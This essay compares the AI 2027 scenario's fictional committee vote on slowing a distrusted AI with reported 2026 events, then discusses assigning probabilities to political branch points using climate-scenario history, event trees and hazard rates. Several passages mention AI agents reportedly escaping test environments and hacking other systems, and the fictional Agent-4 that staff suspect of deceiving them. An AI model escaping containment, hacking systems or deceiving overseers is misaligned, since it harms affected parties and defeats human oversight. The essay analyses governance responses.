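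Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents once, the total would be $400,000. A judge could instead count each person misled as a violation, which would make the total far larger. More importantly, Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and he wants court orders to change those practices. An order could in principle restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which would give a state judge some of the power that AI 2027 gives to a committee in Washington.

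Bonta's office served a subpoena ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement and filed the lawsuit 17 weeks after it, and a ruling could take much longer. At its September 2027 pace, the fictional company OpenBrain would make about 17 years of ordinary algorithmic progress in 17 weeks, so a court that moved at the real speed would be far too late.

By then, Florida had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced the suit as the first by a state. California's case is closer to AI 2027 because it concerns what a company's systems do before anyone outside the company can use them.

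In AI 2027 European leaders can only hold summits and demand a pause. The real European Commission has been able to fine AI companies and restrict their access to the market since August 2026. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission's power may not cover internal testing, however. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption puts such tests out of reach. If they are right, the exemption would also protect a system like Agent-4.

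### A six-week delay worth two or three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until January, a wait of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and smaller research projects would continue.

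Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It came two weeks after California sued Anthropic's main rival, so the company was almost certainly aware of the political risks. But there was no leaked memo about an Anthropic model, no government order and no vote by officials. Anthropic's decision suggests that a company will sometimes slow down under much less pressure than AI 2027's committee faces.

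The six-week training delay seems to have a tiny effect. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length.

Some invented numbers show how so much of it can disappear. Suppose Anthropic's research slows by 20 percent for the six weeks, because most of its work goes on. The company then loses about eight days of progress. If Anthropic contributes a third of the progress across all the leading companies, and the others keep going, the field as a whole loses less than three days. (The AI Futures Project's model is its own, and this is only an illustration.)

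The slowdown vote in AI 2027 is far more effective, delaying superintelligence by four months, partly because no other American company can overtake OpenBrain. Anthropic had close rivals, at least among public models, and nobody merged them into it. When one of several evenly matched companies slows down, it mostly helps the others. This supports the fictional committee members who warn that slowing down alone would sacrifice the lead, although they are worried about losing it to China.

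Two other parts of Anthropic's announcement could matter more later. The company paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. A two-week delay sacrifices little progress in 2026, but at OpenBrain's pace in September 2027 it would sacrifice about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, with DeepCent two months behind. A company could keep this promise for a year and then face a very different decision, so its record would be weak evidence that it would still wait.

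On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them only once they have adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In AI 2027, the trailing companies ask for restraint and the leader resists it, but here two leading companies were asking for it, which weakens that part of the story. An agreement among all the labs would also avoid the problem that makes Anthropic's delay so small, but by early December it was only a proposal.

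Companies clearly can hold back, and reporters will reasonably describe this as a slowdown. A forecaster who thought it very likely that a leading company would slow down before the end of 2026 would have been right, but would have been badly wrong to expect the slowdown to give safety research months of extra time.

### Chinese warnings without a deal

The United States and China had not agreed to a pause or a mutual slowdown by early December 2026. This fits both AI 2027, in which no talks succeed in 2027 in either ending, and the view that the two countries would reach a deal as soon as the danger became obvious.

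What each side said in public changed somewhat. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called it the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Axios had written in July that the US administration "just came around to the idea of AI safety".

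The Qiushi essay is modest evidence that fear of losing control of AI was spreading in China sooner than AI 2027 or Kokotajlo's July interview suggested. It makes a Chinese offer somewhat more plausible, but the Party gives up far less by publishing a warning than it would by letting American inspectors into its datacenters. The essay provides very little evidence about whether an American president would accept an offer.

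### Why this can't settle the vote

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on AI 2040, Scott Alexander credited AI 2027, which he co-wrote, with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", meaning the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In AI 2027, officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027, rival companies demand that the government slow it down in July, and the White House considers replacing its CEO in October. With several such fights in the scenario, at least one was fairly likely to loosely match a real dispute, and Alexander was assessing his own work. The match is still decent evidence that powerful models lead to political fights, though it is weak evidence about who wins them.

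Some people involved in the real events already knew these scenarios. Vice President Vance had read AI 2027, according to Axios, and Greenblatt helped investigate the Hugging Face incident after spending much of the year on AI 2040. Their knowledge could have made events either less or more like the scenarios. An official who remembers the race ending might take a warning more seriously and prevent the events it describes, or might see a real incident as the start of the story and respond as the characters do. The real events are therefore not an independent test of the forecast.

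The larger problem with the comparison is that 2026 is only one case, and its AI was weaker than the scenario's. No company had handed most of its research to a system it distrusted, and no committee had to decide whether to stop using such a system at the risk of losing a two-month lead over China. OpenAI's behavior in July was also mixed. It patched a problem and carried on, then shelved the model when the evidence became overwhelming.

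Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how little such evidence can move the odds. Suppose a reader gives the committee a 40 percent chance of slowing down. Because OpenAI shelved its model, she thinks events like those of 2026 had a 60 percent chance of happening if the committee would slow down and a 50 percent chance if it would race. Her estimate rises to 44 percent. A second reader also starts at 40 percent but gives more weight to the early July patch and the small effect of Anthropic's delay, so he reverses the two figures. His estimate falls to 36 percent, and the two readers now disagree slightly more than they did before the news.

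## How could political branches be given better weights?

AI 2027 gives no odds for the committee's vote, so each of those readers had to invent the starting figure of 40 percent before the news could change it. AI 2027 could have included odds, but scenario writers disagree about whether they should provide them, and climate researchers have argued about the same question for a quarter of a century.

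### Forty scenarios and no odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. One group, A1FI, described a rich world that runs on fossil fuels, and another, B1, a more equal world with clean technology. The report named no "best-guess" scenario and gave no likelihoods. The IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century, but readers couldn't tell how likely the top of that range was.

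The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that without stated odds, people would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely, according to the IPCC's report on mitigation (2007). Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, described asking his audiences whether the egalitarian B1 world was more probable than A1FI. Out of thousands of raised hands, no more than half a dozen were for B1. Yet most of the scenario writers had defended calling the scenarios "equally sound". Schneider argued that politicians have to weigh warming against housing and health, and that if scientists won't give odds, politicians will guess what the scientists think.

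Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed with him that same year. Physics and past temperatures can help scientists estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but emissions in 2080 depend on choices that people haven't made yet, and nobody can repeat the century to count how often each outcome occurs. The IPCC (2007) report on impacts summarized their position as a claim about deep uncertainty, where experts dispute both the models and the numbers that go into them. The probabilities experts give in such cases may misrepresent how little they know.

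Schneider answered that even low-confidence odds would help people set priorities. As an example, he asked why we aren't all working to stop the next large asteroid, and replied that we know the odds are about one in 100 million per year.

Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, took a position in between. They thought the value of probabilities depended on the decision, and that predicting how people will react to a prediction is largely intractable. By the IPCC's account, they also noted that one exact scenario has almost no chance of happening, but if it stands for a cluster of similar futures, people can judge that cluster more or less likely than another. In the case of AI 2027, a forecaster can say more about whether a leading company will stop using its best AI over safety fears than about a 6–4 vote in October 2027.

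### How a no-policy story became a forecast

A later climate scenario, RCP8.5, shows how readers can misjudge a scenario published without odds. Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* explains that RCP8.5's creators meant it as a very high case, at the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time, and attached "no likelihood or preference" to it. Many researchers and journalists nonetheless treated it as business as usual, and the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters published a well-known objection in 2020.

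People were already choosing a default from among the IPCC's emissions scenarios in the 2000s. In *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios*, Schenk and Lensink (2007) noted that one writer had picked A1FI as business as usual. Some of the scenarios' own developers had described B2 as "dynamics as usual", although the official report had no such category.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios for the next round of climate modeling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged it implausible that emissions would be as high as in the old extreme case, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. President Trump responded that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, *On the death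 of RCP8.5*).

The scenario became implausible partly because governments acted, when it had assumed they wouldn't. AI 2027 could have the same problem, because its timelines model assumed no government slowdown. If governments do slow AI and superintelligence arrives years later than the model suggests, critics will probably call the forecast wrong, even though it was conditional on no slowdown.

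Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, because researchers don't agree on the judgments needed to produce them. But they tell readers more than the IPCC did in 2000. Their highest scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible" and their lowest as low as plausible, and they expect both to be less likely than the ones in between. Schenk and Lensink had recommended labels of this kind, such as "extremely optimistic". AI 2027 could have done the same by adding one sentence at the fork to say which ending seemed likelier and whether the probabilities were close.

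### Shell's reason for leaving odds out

Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, described the work in the Harvard Business Review in 1985. His team had prepared managers for a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. Wack thought forecasts tend to fail when managers most need them, because that is when the world stops behaving as it did before. He wanted scenarios to change how managers saw their business. If a planner gives one scenario a 70 percent chance, managers may prepare for that scenario and forget the others.

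Wack also separated events that were already on their way from those that were still open. When heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the plains some days later, so there is no need to assign it odds. Similarly, a scenario that starts in December 2026 can treat it as settled that Democrats will run the committees of Congress from January and that New York's RAISE Act will be in force. It needs odds only for what people do with those powers.

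Even Shell's planners didn't leave likelihood out entirely. Schenk and Lensink cite the experience of the company's scenario group as evidence that a key part of communicating a scenario is telling people how likely it is, mostly in words.

### What carries over to a committee vote

Schneider's warning applies almost unchanged to AI 2027, since readers who aren't given odds tend to treat the endings as equally likely. The difficulty of forecasting distant social trends applies less. The IPCC declined to put odds on the world economy of 2080, whereas AI 2027's vote takes place within a year of December 2026, under a president already in office. The lack of repeated trials doesn't rule out a probability either, if everyone understands it as a degree of belief.

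People's reactions to predictions are a bigger problem for AI than for climate. Global emissions depend on billions of people, but the fictional committee in AI 2027 seems to have about ten members, and the real Vice President has read the scenario. If AI 2027 had given a slowdown a 5 percent chance, an official might have concluded that stopping was hopeless, or might have tried harder to achieve it. This is a reason to present odds carefully, but a vivid story in which everyone dies also influences officials, even if it gives no odds.

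Whether Wack's reason applies depends on what the reader has to decide. A safety team that can prepare for either outcome of the vote doesn't need to know which is more likely, but a foundation does if it has to choose between funding research on verifying treaties and safety work inside a company that keeps racing.

On balance, rough odds with an explanation seem better than none. The harder problem is producing odds that are worth printing.

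### Asking several people

The simplest method is to have several people write down their odds, as AI 2040 did with its authors. This works best if they do so before discussing the question and each person's figures add up to 100 percent. The scenario should then include everyone's full set of numbers, because giving only a range for each plan loses information. In AI 2040, the highest figures for the five plans with odds add up to 125 percent, so nobody could believe all of them at once, and readers can't tell which high and low figures came from the same author.

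Colleagues who have spent a year on the same scenario also share evidence and blind spots, so a narrow range may only mean that they have talked a lot. Including a few critics would help, but officials could still choose the expert they like. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, warned that decision-makers find expert odds most credible when the odds fit their own values and priorities.

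Experts who know which policies are best may be poor at predicting which ones governments will adopt. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) corrected for this in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*. They collected economists' views on the best climate policy, measured how far real policy had fallen short of such advice, and used the gap to estimate the odds of future policies.

They also tried a method that doesn't rely on the economists, called maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the known limits allow. One limit was that the world is very unlikely to spend more of its output on cutting emissions than on health care, which takes about 8 to 10 percent. Another was the current price of carbon permits. The two methods gave similar results. The chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was never more than a few percent, and the median warming by 2100 was around 2.75°C.

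Researchers can put rough odds on political choices when they have a record to work from. For climate policy, they have about half a century of economists' recommendations and a market price for carbon. Nothing comparable exists for a vote on switching off an AI. With no known constraints, maximum entropy would give AI 2027's two endings 50 percent each, the same odds an uninformed reader would start with.

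### Conditional questions

Authors can also ask people outside the project for forecasts. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published AI scenarios with accompanying questions on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts.

The useful questions about a branch point are conditional. For example, if a major newspaper reports by the end of 2027 that a leading AI company's own staff think its best system is deceiving them, will the company stop using that system for at least a month within 90 days of the report? If no such report appears, the forecasting site cancels the question and scores nobody. The wording has to be precise enough for a stranger to settle the answer, so authors have to decide exactly what their branch represents.

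The main weakness of conditional questions is that they are cancelled if the condition isn't met. If the condition has a 5 percent chance, a forecaster who spends a day on the question has a 95 percent chance of getting no score for it, so she will probably work on something else. Authors can partly avoid this by asking about nearer steps, such as whether Congress will subpoena an AI company by mid-2027. The answers will show which forecasters understand the politics, though perhaps not which of them can predict a crisis.

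The answers are also easy to misread as advice. Suppose the evidence against an AI is strong in a quarter of cases and weak in the rest, and that leaking it has no effect on the company. When the evidence is strong, staff leak it 80 percent of the time and the company stops 60 percent of the time. When it is weak, those figures are 20 percent and 10 percent.

| | Share of all cases | Chance that the company stops |
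|---|---|---|
| Staff leak the evidence | 35% | 39% |
| Staff don't leak it | 65% | 14% |

A good forecaster would correctly answer 39 percent if there is a leak and 14 percent if there isn't. A whistleblower might think leaking would nearly triple the chance of a stop, when in this example it would change nothing. The gap exists only because strong evidence makes both leaks and stops more likely. The 39 percent figure is right for weighting a branch that follows a leak, but someone deciding whether to leak needs to know what the leak would cause, which the question doesn't measure.

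### A tree with room for everything else

An event tree starts from one event and divides into everything that could happen next, with the chances at each split adding up to 100 percent. AI 2027's October chapter resembles one but has only two branches. The most valuable addition is a branch for "something else", such as a court order, a President who overrules the committee, or an AI that acts before the vote.

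Suppose an author gives 45 percent to a vote to continue, 30 percent to a vote to stop and 25 percent to other outcomes. If she deletes the last branch and rescales the other two, the chance of a vote to stop rises to 40 percent, even though she has no new evidence.

An author who keeps the "something else" branch has to admit how little anyone knows about it. If the chance of a slowdown within that branch could be anywhere from 10 to 70 percent, the total chance of a slowdown is between about 33 and 48 percent. That range is uncomfortably wide, but it reflects the uncertainty. If "something else" is the most likely branch, the author should probably split it up, and may find that her story is about the wrong event.

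There is no good rule for how much weight to give a branch for outcomes the scenario doesn't list. Authors could check how often events followed none of the listed paths in older scenarios, but few AI scenarios are old enough. A bigger tree isn't necessarily better, because each split needs another guess. After six or seven splits, the final probabilities look precise but mostly reflect those guesses. An ordinary tree also fixes the order of events and usually their dates.

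### A chance every month

For politics, the dates may be the biggest problem. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month that the government intervenes to slow AI, given that it hasn't done so already. This is a hazard rate. The chance that nothing happens in one month is 97 percent, and the chance that nothing happens in two is 0.97 × 0.97. The chance of an intervention within n months is therefore:

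1 − 0.97ⁿ

This gives about 31 percent over 12 months and 84 percent over 60. The government is equally willing to act in both cases but has more time in the longer one.

The table applies the invented 3 percent rate to the period between the superhuman coder and the committee vote, at the story's speed and at the fastest and slowest speeds that AI 2027 gives as plausible.

| Speed of AI progress | Length of the period | Chance that the government intervenes first |
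|---|---|---|
| Five times faster | 6 weeks | 4% |
| As in the story | 7 months | 19% |
| Five times slower | 35 months | 66% |

Two people who agree about how Washington behaves could therefore still disagree about the chance of an intervention, with one putting it at 4 percent and the other at 66 percent, because they disagree about AI research. Fixing the branch point in October 2027 hides this effect, because every reader sees the same committee meet after the same seven months.

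The chance of an intervention at the story's own speed also isn't a reliable estimate of the overall chance. If the fast and slow versions each have a 20 percent chance and the story's speed has 60 percent, the overall chance of an intervention is 25 percent, not 19, because the slow version raises it more than the fast version lowers it. Anyone with a computer model of AI timelines could include this chance by drawing a random number for each simulated month to decide whether the government acts. In some runs it would act and the research would slow down. The published dates would then reflect the chance of an intervention rather than an assumption that none occurs.

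A constant rate is too simple, since governments pay more attention after something goes wrong. Suppose the monthly chance of an intervention is 3 percent until AI agents do something alarming in public, 10 percent for the next six months, and 3 percent again after that. If the incident comes after four months, the chance of an intervention within the year rises from 31 to 56 percent. If it comes after ten months, the chance is only 40 percent, because most of the six-month period falls in the following year. Forecasters would therefore also have to estimate the odds of the incident.

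It also needs a view on what governments respond to. The table assumes that time matters, but officials might react mainly to what AI does. Faster progress would then fit the same frightening events into less time, raising the monthly rate. If officials could react instantly, the chance might stay at 19 percent however fast the story ran. But they need time to act. California took 17 weeks to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, longer than the whole six-week version of the story. The effect of speed is probably smaller than the table suggests but still large.

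Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the monthly rate of intervention. At a rate of 3 percent, the chance of seeing no intervention in 20 months, about the time between AI 2027's publication and December 2026, would be 54 percent. At 0.5 percent, it would be 90 percent. Twenty months without intervention would therefore hardly help distinguish the two rates. Yet over the next 60 months, the chance of intervention would be 84 percent at the higher rate and 26 percent at the lower.

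Even whether those 20 months included an intervention depends on the definition. Three states passed AI safety laws and California went to court. These count if an intervention is any binding rule or legal action, but not if it is an order to stop using a particular AI.

The rate after an incident is even harder to estimate. The Hugging Face break-in is the obvious case, but one case can't establish a rate, particularly when the company shelved the model on its own and left the government with less to do. Forecasters could use rates from nuclear accidents or drug scandals, but the choice of comparison would largely determine the answer. An author can probably do no better than publish results for low, middle and high rates and let readers choose.

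### Testing a policy without odds

Some uses of a political branch don't need better weights. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that people who recommend AI policies test each one by trying to write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, something is wrong with the policy or with their understanding of it.

The essay applies the test to liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. It places this policy in AI 2027 at the point when OpenBrain has doubts about Agent-4 and DeepCent is two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it doesn't give OpenBrain a way to avoid both losing control of its AI and losing its lead. A supporter can reply that liability is only one part of a larger package, or that misuse by criminals is the more likely danger. The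 essay accepts both replies, but the story is still useful because the supporter has had to specify which danger the policy is meant to address.

The team found a gap in its own plan in the same way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then noticed that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist. The team added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed what the team thought governments should do now.

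Scenario writers should keep asking whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already acted in their own best interests. A government that signs a treaty but still has a reason to cheat will look for a way out, and the scenario has to account for that. One commenter on the essay objected that this test fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. If that is right, writers can't work out a president's choice from his incentives, so they have good reason to write both branches and check whether the policy holds up in each.

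Testing a policy against both branches doesn't require odds, just as engineers can learn from a crash test without knowing how likely a crash is. A policy that fails whichever way the committee votes is a bad policy, whatever the odds of each vote. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues more broadly for comparing strategies across several plausible futures, on the grounds that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions in this field.

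When a policy helps in only one branch, the odds of that branch matter, but a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose the government could make OpenBrain keep an older, safer system ready to take over from Agent-4. The preparation costs 1 unit whatever happens and saves 10 units of disruption if the committee votes to stop, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of that vote is above 10 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can both support it. For climate policy, Lempert and colleagues recommend starting with a policy, looking for the futures in which it does badly, and then asking how likely those futures would have to be to justify choosing something else.

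A scenario built for testing policies can mislead when someone uses it as a forecast. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's GO-Science, includes no policy intervention by the UK government because officials are meant to add their own policies and see what changes. That is sensible, but the omission is not evidence of whether the government will act, and the history of RCP8.5 suggests that someone will eventually read the scenarios as a forecast.

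Passing the test doesn't prove much either, since a writer can adjust a story so that almost any policy works. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a builder who wants a contract, which is necessary but not enough to get hired. The essay describes relying too heavily on a single scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of the method. It also says that probabilities fit poorly in a story, since it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". A box beside the branch point could give the probabilities instead.

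### What to print at the fork

Authors who put a political branch point in a scenario should tell readers:

- whether they chose each branch because they thought it likely, instructive or desirable;
- which wider group of futures each branch stands for, in terms that a stranger could check;
- the chance of reaching the branch point at all, and then the chance of each branch and of something else;
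- each author's own figures and their date, or, if the authors won't give figures, which branch they think likelier and whether it is close;
- how those odds would change if AI progressed twice as fast or half as fast, or if a serious incident became public first.
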